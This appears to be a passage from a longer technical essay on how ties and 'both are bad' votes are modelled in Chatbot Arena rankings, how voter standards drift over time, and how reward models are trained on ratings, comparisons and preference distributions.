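In most preference datasets, annotators must pick a winner or, at most, can declare a tie. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, also lets voters reject both answers. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots side by side, and presses one of four buttons to say that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The chatbots' names appear only after the vote.

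A voter who presses the fourth button, "both are bad", makes an absolute judgment that both answers fall below some standard. A vote for a win or a tie can't express this. There is no button for "both are good", so voters can't record the opposite judgment. A voter who thinks both answers are bad but one is slightly better can record either the preference or the rejection, but not both.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed a public log of about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, in which 18.7% were plain ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". More than a third of the votes therefore have no winner, and anyone who computes a ranking has to decide how to handle them.

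### Three ways to count a tie

The simplest method gives each side half a win and then fits the Bradley-Terry model as usual. The other two methods give ties a probability of their own. Write the chatbots' Bradley-Terry strengths as $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967,

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}, \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_j}{\pi_j + \nu\pi_i},$$

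and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The parameter ν is at least 1, and its logarithm is a threshold. On each occasion, the voter perceives some difference between the answers, and if it is smaller than the threshold, the voter calls a tie.

Davidson's model, from 1970, has no threshold. The three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

$$\pi_i \;:\; \pi_j \;:\; \delta\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j},$$

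so the weight of a tie is the geometric mean of the two strengths times a parameter δ that sets how common ties are. The table applies both models to chatbots with strengths of 4 and 1, with ν = 2 and δ = 1. At these settings, two equally strong chatbots would tie a third of the time in either model.

| Model | Stronger wins | Weaker wins | Tie | Odds when there is a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
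| Bradley-Terry | 0.80 | 0.20 | none | 4 to 1 |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 6 to 1 |
| Davidson, δ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 4 to 1 |

Only Davidson's model keeps the 4-to-1 odds, because it adds a weight for ties without changing the ratio of the other two weights. The Rao-Kupper threshold turns narrow wins into ties, and a larger share of the weaker chatbot's wins are narrow. The weaker chatbot therefore loses 44% of the wins it would have had under the Bradley-Terry model, while the stronger one loses 17%. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, connect Davidson's property with Luce's axiom, the principle that the odds between two options shouldn't depend on what else is available.

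Counting each tie as half a win shrinks the gaps between scores. If voters behaved as in the Davidson row, the stronger chatbot would collect 0.57 + 0.14 = 0.71 of the points, and a Bradley-Terry fit would give it odds of 2.5 to 1. The order of the chatbots is less affected. Firth and colleagues note that when every chatbot meets every other equally often, Davidson's model gives the same ranking as a table that awards two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of δ.

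None of the three methods measures absolute quality. In both tie models, the probability of a tie depends only on the ratio of the two chatbots' strengths, so two excellent chatbots would tie as often as two terrible ones if the pairs were equally well matched.

### How the tie models fit Arena votes

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted 30 versions of these models to 1.37 million Arena comparisons among 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the data, a share too small to include the "both are bad" votes as well. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models fitted almost equally well, with average losses per vote of 1.0095 and 1.0100, but both predicted ties poorly. The predicted number of ties for a typical pair of chatbots, weighted towards the pairs that met most often, was off by about 104 for Rao-Kupper and 110 for Davidson.

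The remedy was to let the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair by adding several parameters for each chatbot. With twenty per chatbot, the Rao-Kupper error fell from 104 to 17, but much of that gain came from fitting noise. On a tenth of the data held back from training, the error was 67 with a single tie parameter, 32 with ten parameters per chatbot and 66 with twenty. The rankings barely changed between versions. Kendall's tau between any two of the 30 rankings was at least 0.96, so they agreed on the order of at least 98% of pairs.

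One reason a single parameter fails is that some chatbots are closely related. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that 44% of votes between two versions of the same chatbot were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated chatbots. These shares are so high that they must include "both are bad" votes. When voters did pick a winner between two versions, their votes were more one-sided than the scores predicted, with log odds 1.37 times as large as for unrelated chatbots with the same gap in scores.

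Thurstone's law can explain why two versions of one chatbot tie more often while the better version also wins a larger share of the decisive votes. The two versions share most of their quirks, which cancel in the comparison as a judge's mood does, leaving less noise in the difference. Suppose the gap in quality is 0.3 and the tie threshold is 0.4. If the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, voters tie 30% of the time and the better version takes 66% of the decisive votes. If the standard deviation falls to 0.7, ties rise to 40% and the better version's share rises to 74%. Bakshi and colleagues mention a threshold model of this kind but leave fitting it to later work.

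### What a draw says about the prompt

Tie models assume that voters declare a draw because the chatbots are similar in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, suspected that draws depend more on the prompt. For example, a strong chatbot and a weak one will both correctly name the capital of France.

They used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on chatbots that search the web and 30,000 on chatbots that read images. Four rating systems went through each set in order, predicting every vote from the current ratings and then updating them. One of the four was Elo, the system used in chess. Its update after a vote is

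$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + K(y - E),$$

where $E$ is the expected result, $K$ sets the size of the step, and $y$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. A chatbot that expected 0.8 and drew loses 0.3$K$, and its opponent gains the same amount, so every draw pulls the two ratings together.

Skipping these updates improved the predictions, even though the votes to be predicted still included draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of the Bradley-Terry model, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain doesn't come from fewer updates. The gain is still small. For example, the Bradley-Terry version's accuracy on the search chatbots rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

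Part of the gain could come from undoing the shrinkage of the gaps between ratings. But accuracy still rose by a median of 0.7% when the task was only to name the winner, which depends on the order of the ratings and not on the gaps. Draws were evidently adding noise to the order. This needn't conflict with the stable rankings that Ameli and colleagues found. They fitted all the votes at once, which averages out the noise, whereas a run of draws can shift a rating that is updated after every vote.

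Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of votes on other prompts were draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be. Draws were less likely on the most subjective prompts, and no other rating made a significant difference.

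Draws were about equally common however close the two chatbots' ratings were, except in the most unequal tenth of pairings, where they were slightly rarer (risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96). Tang and colleagues take this as support for their view that draws don't indicate equal ability. But it is only weak evidence against Davidson's model, which also predicts a flat curve. At odds of 4 to 1, a gap of about 240 Elo points, its tie probability in the table is 0.29, compared with 0.33 for equally rated chatbots, a ratio of 0.86. The Rao-Kupper ratio is 0.67, so the flat curve is stronger evidence against that threshold model. In either case, a single draw is poor evidence that two chatbots are equally good.

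### Two kinds of draw in one category

Tang and colleagues describe a site where voters choose left, right or a draw, but Arena also had a fourth option, "both are bad". Draws make up roughly 30 to 40% of each of their datasets. In the log that Chen and colleagues used, plain ties and "both are bad" votes add up to 35.7%. The datasets differ, but the similar percentages strongly suggest that the draws in Tang and colleagues' data include both kinds of vote.

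If so, nearly half of the "draws" were never claims that the answers were equal. A voter can reject two answers of very different quality because neither is good enough. Treating that vote as a draw moves the two chatbots' ratings closer together, even though the voter didn't say the answers were equal. Skipping such updates should help for that reason alone.

Pooling also obscures the effect of difficulty. As prompts get harder, plain ties presumably become rarer and joint rejections more common. If ties fell from 25% to 12% between easy and hard prompts while rejections rose from 10% to 23%, the total would stay at 35% and difficulty would appear not to matter. There is some evidence that joint rejections are less common on easy prompts. Chen and colleagues found "both are bad" on 14.7% of votes for easy English prompts, against 17.1% for all prompts in their main sample. The extra draws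 on very easy prompts are therefore probably plain ties, and the surplus of plain ties may be larger than 1.37 suggests.

Pooling the two kinds of draw does little harm to chatbot rankings. Chen and colleagues report that ratings that count both kinds as half a win correlate at 0.999 with ratings that ignore draws. Pooling can have a larger effect on estimates of how one-sided the votes are. Using Davidson's model, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier for two versions of a chatbot of 1.43 with plain ties only and 1.21 with every tie included.

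### A zero point from rejected answers

Pooling also throws away the one absolute verdict in the data. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, kept it by extending the Rao-Kupper model. They trained a language model to read a prompt and predict each chatbot's strength on that prompt, and they imagined an extra competitor, a "bad" chatbot with a score fixed at 0 and so a strength of 1. The probabilities become

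$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j + 1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \pi_i + \pi_j},$$

with the same formula for $j$ and the remainder for a plain tie. The 1 in each denominator breaks the symmetry that hides the level. The table keeps the ratio of strengths at 4 to 1 and ν at 2 while changing both strengths together.

| Strengths | Stronger wins | Weaker wins | Tie | Both bad |
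|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The ordinary tie models would give the same predictions in all three rows. In this model, the share of rejections shows where the pair stands relative to what voters consider "bad", much as ratings show where an answer stands relative to the edges of the rating bands. Frick and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's score reflects its absolute quality, not just its quality relative to other chatbots. That holds as long as voters keep the same idea of "bad". Only their standard determines what a score of 0 means, so if they become stricter, every chatbot's score falls even though the chatbots haven't changed.

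### Harsher verdicts on unchanged chatbots

Chen and colleagues tested whether voters' standards change over time. They kept only votes between chatbots that don't change, meaning dated versions that a company promises not to alter and open-weight chatbots released as a single fixed file. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. Within each pair, they estimated how the share of each kind of vote changed from month to month.

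They describe a vote with a simple model. The voter perceives qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$ in the two answers and has an acceptance threshold $r$. The vote is "both are bad" if

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r,$$

and otherwise the better answer wins. (The model leaves out plain ties.) With the pair held fixed, rejections can become more common because the threshold rises, because the voter looks more closely and finds more flaws, or because the answers get worse for reasons outside the voter, such as harder prompts.

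The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs of models were compared at least 50 times in each of two periods, mid-2023 and 2024. Between those periods, the share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share of plain ties stayed level, so the additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner.

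From January to August 2024, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger chatbot about as often throughout. Its share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval that allows a change of up to 1.9 points either way over the whole period. Rejections rose by about 14 points in the same months. Early in the 2023 record, when there were few votes and few chatbots, the stronger chatbot's share fell by as much as 9.4 points before it settled. The claim that comparisons held steady is therefore based on the period from December 2023 onwards.

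Chen and colleagues point out that the threshold model doesn't guarantee a flat share, since a higher threshold changes which comparisons end with a winner. It does guarantee one if each perceived quality is the answer's score plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. This noise produces Bradley-Terry probabilities, and it makes the perceived quality of the better answer independent of which answer is better. For strengths of 4 and 1, a threshold of 1.04 produces 17% rejections and a threshold of 1.53 produces 34%, but the stronger chatbot takes 80% of the remaining votes both times. One would therefore expect a flat share if voters followed the Bradley-Terry model and only the threshold moved.

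As with ratings, the votes determine the scores only relative to the threshold, because lowering both scores by 0.5 has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.5.

### Voters, prompts or chatbots

Voters could have become stricter because the same people raised their standards or because more critical people joined. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. They compared votes within the same identifier, so a change in who votes can't produce either of their results. Rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared the same identifier's votes on the same pair of chatbots more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68 because only 11,642 votes qualified.

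Newcomers also arrived with higher standards over time. With each later month of arrival, people were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject the same pair on their first recorded vote. Meeting a strong chatbot in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next. All of this would fit a slow adjustment to better chatbots in general. The average rating on Arena rose by 245 points over the period, so a chatbot from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the site-wide share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%.

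The main rival explanation is that prompts became harder. The within-voter test can't rule this out, because the same person may ask harder questions after months of practice. Chen and colleagues controlled for language, length, code, mathematics and seven labels of difficulty, which reduced the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57. On easy English prompts it was 1.30. But the log doesn't contain the prompts, and the controls together explain just 2% of the variation in votes within a pair. If unrecorded features of the prompts changed in the same direction, and a full description of the prompts could explain 10% of the variation, the trend would shrink to about 0.98. The description would have to explain 23% to remove the trend. Harder prompts therefore probably explain some of the rise but are unlikely to explain all of it.

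The companies might also have changed how they ran supposedly fixed chatbots. Among chatbots whose answers kept the same average length, a rough sign that nothing had changed, rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month.

### Re-anchoring with frozen references

If standards drift for all chatbots together, an analyst can measure the drift on some and subtract it from others. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 unchanged chatbots that had at least 10,000 votes each. For each chatbot, they used pairs that didn't include it to estimate how rejections changed from month to month, then subtracted those changes from its own record. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse, with an average trend of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average trend was 0.19 points a month, and only three had a significant upward trend.

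Suppose a company sees rejections of its chatbot rise from 15% to 22% in five months. If rejections of unchanged reference chatbots rose by 6 points over the same period, only 1 point of the increase is specific to the company's chatbot. Without the reference chatbots, the company might spend weeks looking for a nonexistent fault in its product.

The correction removes any change the chatbots share, including the effect of harder prompts, so its success shows that the drift was shared but not what caused it. It also assumes that a change in standards adds the same number of percentage points to every chatbot's rejection rate. In the Gumbel version of the threshold model, raising the threshold from 1.04 to 1.53 increases the rejection rate from 17% to 34% for an average pair, but only from 5% to 16% for a very strong pair. The assumption caused little error in this log because the strongest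 and weakest thirds of pairs had similar trends, at 1.75 and 1.63 points a month. A reference set of weak chatbots could still overcorrect the rejection rate of a much better one.

It isn't always right to remove the drift, either. A developer needs a fixed standard to tell whether the chatbot has changed, but today's standard to tell whether today's users are satisfied. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting both.

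The votes alone leave some questions unanswered. The voter identifier comes from a network address, which several people may share. Arena's visitors chose to compare chatbots, and the general public may have become stricter more slowly or not at all. Chatbot quality rose almost linearly over time, so the data can't separate the effect of exposure to better chatbots from that of anything else that grew over those months. The log also ends in August 2024, several generations of chatbots ago. A direct test would have people rate the same saved answers at intervals. Chen and colleagues also propose collecting a forced choice and a separate verdict on whether each answer is acceptable, so that voters don't have to omit one kind of information to record the other.

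### What a leaderboard's interval covers

Arena publishes each chatbot's score with a confidence interval. One common way to compute such an interval is the bootstrap, which redraws the recorded votes at random many times, refits the scores each time, and reports the range that contains most of the results. The interval reflects how much the score could vary depending on which votes happened to be recorded. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes in its description of Arena's method that the interval is valid only if the conditions of the Bradley-Terry model hold.

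Even then, Ameli and colleagues call the problem of putting an interval around a single score "intrinsically ill-posed", because votes determine only the differences between scores. On the sky question, A leads B by 2.2 ± 0.44. Fixing B's score at 0 puts all the uncertainty on A, fixing A's score puts it all on B, and setting the average to 0 gives each score ± 0.22.

Ranks depend only on score differences, so an analyst can avoid the problem by working with those. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that ranks inferred from separate score intervals are generally invalid. The sounder procedure, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also follows, puts an interval around every difference. If the interval for A minus B is entirely above zero, A is certified as better. A chatbot's worst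 possible rank is then the total number of chatbots minus the number certified as worse than it, and its best possible rank is one plus the number certified as better. In October 2024, Arena's default rank was a version of this best possible rank, according to *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024).

The intervals also have to account for the number of comparisons. A board with 129 chatbots has 8,256 pairs, and if each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true difference, about 400 will miss. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true differences. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) applied a correction of this type to about 140,000 Arena votes. For about half the chatbots, the range of possible ranks matched the one Arena published, and for the others it was wider.

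More votes would narrow all these intervals but would not reduce the errors that come from the statistical model. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but Bakshi and colleagues calculate an expected win rate of 60.3% from the two chatbots' results against shared opponents. The sampling error in the first figure is only about 1.1 percentage points either way. A company deciding whether a new version beats the old one should therefore look at the direct votes between them rather than the gap on the leaderboard.

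An interval is also calculated for a particular mix of prompts and opponents. The score is close to an average win rate, the Borda count discussed earlier, on whatever prompts visitors happened to submit. Frick and colleagues report that questions about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so a chatbot could be the best at SQL and its score would barely rise. They say a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so a ranking for SQL alone would require between half a million and a million Arena votes in total.

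The interval also doesn't measure whether the answers are good enough. In August 2024, voters rejected both answers in about a fifth of all comparisons. A leaderboard that counts each of those votes as half a win for each model would give the same ranks and intervals if they had all been ties between two excellent answers.

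## Training experiments: reward models that report uncertainty

A leaderboard scores about a hundred chatbots, using thousands of votes on each. A reward model scores answers that nobody has judged, so it has to generalise from judgments of other answers. Developers have trained reward models on ratings, on comparisons and on both, and some newer models output a spread with each score to indicate its uncertainty.

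### Rating and comparing the same answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran a closely matched test of training reward models on ratings and on comparisons. Annotators read a prompt with two answers and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Then they said which answer was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on either the ratings or the comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

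They tried two ways of using the strength of a preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -m\,\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The margin version follows Meta's method for Llama 2. The weighted version counts a "much better" as three votes. If half the annotators find A much better and the other half find B slightly better, the weighted votes are 3 to 1 and the fitted gap is log 3, or 1.1, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry loss gives 0. The gap then begins to reflect how much people care as well as how many of them there are. (In this dataset the weighting acts across similar pairs, because the researchers had averaged the verdicts on each pair beforehand.)

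| Training method | RewardBench score, from the original chatbot | RewardBench score, from the rating-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

With 2,985 prompts, the standard error of a score is about half a point, so the 0.3-point difference between regression and the best Bradley-Terry model in the first column is not evidence that either is better. Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons were equally good, as long as the comparisons included preference strengths.

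The second column shows the results of training on ratings first and then on comparisons. The researchers attribute the improvement to complementary information, since annotators often preferred one of two answers that they had rated equally. A model that has already learned from ratings also starts the second stage with sensible scores. But plain comparisons and margins added nothing to the 93.0 that ratings alone had achieved, while weighted comparisons added 0.7 points. The researchers then reached 94.1 by moving the model's weights further in the direction the comparisons had moved them. They chose how far from 28 settings, and the result of a search like that is usually due partly to chance.

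The annotators saw both answers while rating them, which probably made the ratings and the stated preferences more alike than they would otherwise be. The difference between two ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. In an early experiment, the researchers also turned the ratings into comparisons by subtraction. Bradley-Terry models trained on these comparisons were noticeably worse than those trained on direct comparisons.

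The combined model ranked answers best, but its scores no longer had a fixed meaning. The rating-trained model's scores typically stay between 0, for an unhelpful answer, and 4, for a perfectly helpful one. The final combined model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so it did not constrain their overall level during the second stage of training. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering answers by a quality threshold and Bradley-Terry models for RLHF.

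### When the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that developers need not worry about the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores, because the model is meant to find the better answer and any scores in the right order will do that.

Sun, Shen and Ton point out that a typical answer in a preference dataset appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to learn how features of the text relate to quality. They prove that a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss approaches the true scores, up to a constant, if those scores vary smoothly with the features and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. But an error in a win probability $p$ causes an error about $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large in the score gap. That factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and 101 when one answer wins 99%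 of the time, so the estimated gaps between very unequal answers are the least reliable.

Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log odds serve as the answer's score. After more than 12,000 training runs on six language models, they conclude that classifiers are an effective and more flexible substitute for the Bradley-Terry model.

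An ideal classifier of this kind learns how often an answer wins its comparisons, which is the Borda count if all pairs are equally common. For the sky question, the counts of 0.93, 0.415 and 0.155 become scores of 2.59, −0.34 and −1.70. The order is right, but the gaps are 2.9 and 1.4 instead of 2.2 and 1. The output also looks like an absolute measure of an answer's quality, but it depends on the other answers in the comparisons. A good answer that was always compared with slightly better ones would get a low probability.

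Picking the best of several finished answers requires only the order of their rewards, but RLHF with a penalty on drifting from the starting chatbot also depends on the size of the gaps between them. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the answer's reward. If A and B were equally likely at first and β is 1, a gap of 2.2 makes A about nine times as likely as B. Doubling the gap makes A about 81 times as likely, although the order hasn't changed.

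Sun, Shen and Ton also want reward models to rank answers to different prompts correctly. They added comparisons across prompts to their tests because comparisons within each prompt can't supply that ranking. For example, judging a good answer about the sky to be better than a poor answer about a medicine's dose would help to set the reward levels of the two prompts relative to each other.

### Strength from response times

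Annotators can state how strong a preference is, as they did for HelpSteer2-Preference, or put a price on it, as Whitfill and Slocum had them do. In ResponseRank (December 2025), Kaufmann and colleagues instead infer preference strength from the order of annotators' response times, and train the reward model so that its score gaps follow that order.

Suppose an annotator makes three comparisons, and the reward model currently puts the chosen answers ahead by 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, from the fastest verdict to the slowest. ResponseRank adds an imaginary fourth comparison with a gap of 0 and draws from the four one at a time, each with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{gap}}$. The chance of drawing them in the observed order, with the imaginary one last, is

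$$\frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7}+e^{1.0}+e^{0.5}+1}\times\frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0}+e^{0.5}+1}\times\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+1} = 0.16,$$

and training raises it. The last factor is σ(0.5), the Bradley-Terry probability. A group with only one comparison therefore gives the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and developers can mix timed and untimed data.

The savings in data that Kaufmann and colleagues found with simulated judges disappeared when they shuffled the times among the comparisons, so the savings depended on the times themselves. They also measured whether the model had learned the sizes of the gaps by correlating the absolute values of the true and predicted gaps. Researchers can compute this correlation exactly only when they know the true utilities, as in a simulation.

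For language data, they ranked the comparisons by how much annotators agreed, and again report better results than from using only which response was preferred. But agreement is a win rate, so, like response time, it may measure how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. At best, the method recovers the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, and the scores still don't show how good a response is in absolute terms.

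### Spread between judges

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their result on the Borda count, replaces each answer's score with a distribution. The distribution should cover the utilities that different judges, or the same judge under different instructions, would assign to the answer. In the simplest version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the loss when $a$ beats $b$ is

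$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's law with the correlation set to zero. A second, "categorical" version replaces each answer's normal curve with probabilities over several fixed utility levels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. In half of the comparisons annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on the mixture doesn't know which instruction applied. They measured the effect with

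$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } \mu \text{ across answers}}{\text{variance of } \mu \text{ across answers} + \text{average } \sigma^2},$$

the share of all variation in utility that the text of the answers accounts for. For the normal version it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical version it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

$r^2$ fell when the researchers mixed two standards, as it should, but it would also fall if annotators became careless. Comparisons also don't determine its exact value, because adding a different constant to each prompt's means raises the variance of μ without changing any prediction. If the average σ² is 1, constants with a variance of 7 would raise $r^2$ from 0.53 to 0.89. The drop is a useful warning that something is missing from the data, but the value of $r^2$ can't be taken as the share of variance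 that disagreement causes.

A more basic problem is that the spread learned for a single answer may not reflect how much judges disagree about its quality. Suppose a generous judge values A at 5 and B at 4, while a strict judge values them at 2 and 1. Both prefer A, so the method would find almost no spread, although the judges are three points apart on each answer. If it did learn the true spreads, it would draw the two values separately, sometimes pairing the strict judge's 2 for A with the generous judge's 4 for B, and would predict that B wins a quarter of the time. The formula treats the two answers' errors as independent, which fails whenever one annotator judges both. As the earlier results on Thurstone's model showed, comparisons cannot separate each answer's variance from the covariance between answers, so the network's σ for an answer is definite only because the method assumes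 independence.

The assumption can still give sensible results when most answers are uncontroversial. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, four fifths of the options had the same utility for everyone. The rest were worth either a lot or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. The same toss applied to both options in a comparison, so the errors of two variable options were far from independent. The method still assigned large spreads to the variable options, probably because each was mostly compared with options of fixed utility, which served as reference points.

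### Training with ties and strong preferences

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on all annotators' verdicts, including ties and the strength of each preference. They modeled the difference between two answers' utilities with Thurstone's full law, including the correlation ρ. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference.

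Letting annotators report ties and strength of preference changes what the data determine. Suppose two panels would each split 50–50 between A and B if they had to pick a winner, so plain comparisons can't distinguish them. If 80% of the first panel call a tie, the difference between A and B must have a standard deviation of 0.39. If 40% of the second panel significantly prefer A and 40% significantly prefer B, the standard deviation must be 5.9.

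But this is the spread of the difference, and the data don't determine how much of it belongs to each answer. Zhang and colleagues settle that by setting ρ to the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant tuned on separate data. This is reasonable for two near-copies, which annotators will judge alike. It doesn't work for the generous and strict judges, because they never call a tie and so ρ is set to zero, even though their utilities for A and B are perfectly correlated.

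The table shows how often each model picked the answer an annotator preferred, and how well it detected split pairs, which have significant preferences on both sides. AUROC measures detection as the chance that the model ranks a random split pair as more divisive than a random pair that isn't split, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
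|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all verdicts | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, independent errors, no ties or strengths | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strengths | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The model in the third row uses the loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues and ignores ties. Its accuracy on MultiPref is close to chance, while the model trained with ties and strengths matches the Bradley-Terry models. This difference can't be attributed to ties alone, because the two models also differ in their use of strengths and their treatment of correlation.

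Zhang and colleagues report that their model improves AUROC on MultiPref by 0.16 over standard reward models, from 0.458 to 0.615. Some of this improvement comes from the baseline, which treats a small score gap as the sign of a split pair and does worse than guessing. Reversing that rule would give an AUROC of 0.542 with the same Bradley-Terry model. It would give 0.600 with Nemotron, the large reward model that came out of HelpSteer2-Preference, which scored 0.400 under the original rule. With 500 test pairs, the standard error is about 0.04, so the difference between 0.600 and 0.615 is too small to distinguish them. The learned variances do help identify split pairs, but much less than the 0.16 improvement suggests.

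The best detector, which scored 0.648, learned from ratings. It predicts what share of annotators will give an answer each mark from 1 to 5, and counts the answer as divisive if it predicts both 1s and 5s. Its spread for an answer comes from several people's ratings of that answer and requires no assumption about the other answer in the pair. The spread also includes differences in how annotators use the scale, so the generous and strict judges would look divided even though they agree on the winner.

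Zhang and colleagues applied this detector to WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' prompts. They read the 5% of prompts that the detector rated most divisive, which came to 50. In 21 of these, some chatbots had complied with a request that others refused, and WildBench's judge always favoured the answer that complied. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. The researchers didn't report how common such cases were among the other prompts, but the list would probably be useful to a developer looking for questions on which users will disagree.

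### Distributions with more than one peak

A normal curve has one peak, so it can't represent a split between two groups of raters. Two reward models from 2026 allow other shapes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every mark from 1 to 9, using the language model's probabilities for those digits. Training on comparisons raises the probability that a mark drawn for the winning answer exceeds a mark drawn independently for the losing one.

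They argue that several peaks can represent disagreement among annotators. The loss can also produce peaks where there is no disagreement. Suppose two answers are equally good and every annotator votes by tossing a coin, so the votes split evenly. The loss counts a tied draw as a failure, so distributions that never tie can achieve a lower loss. One solution that minimises the loss gives the first answer a 5 every time and gives the second a 1 half the time and a 9 the other half. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.81 when both answers' scores are spread evenly from 1 to 9. Swapping the two distributions gives the same loss, so the votes don't show which answer should have the peaks. Comparisons with other answers would rule out some of these solutions, but a two-peaked distribution is not by itself evidence that annotators disagree.

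The same paper also tests the effect of adding a small amount of information about absolute quality. AI annotators, with some manual correction, labelled answers as good, normal or bad, and the researchers trained the model to score good answers from 7 to 9, normal ones from 4 to 6 and bad ones from 1 to 3. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies for the three quality levels fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The model's accuracy at picking the better answer changed little, going from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench and from 68.5% to 68.9% on average over three other benchmarks. As one would expect from the mathematics, the absolute labels improved the level of the scores but did little to improve their order.

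Even before this step, in a check on 200 answers that experts had picked as clearly good or clearly poor, the model generally scored the good ones above 5 and the poor ones below 5. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores, so the language model had presumably learned roughly what an 8 means during its earlier training.

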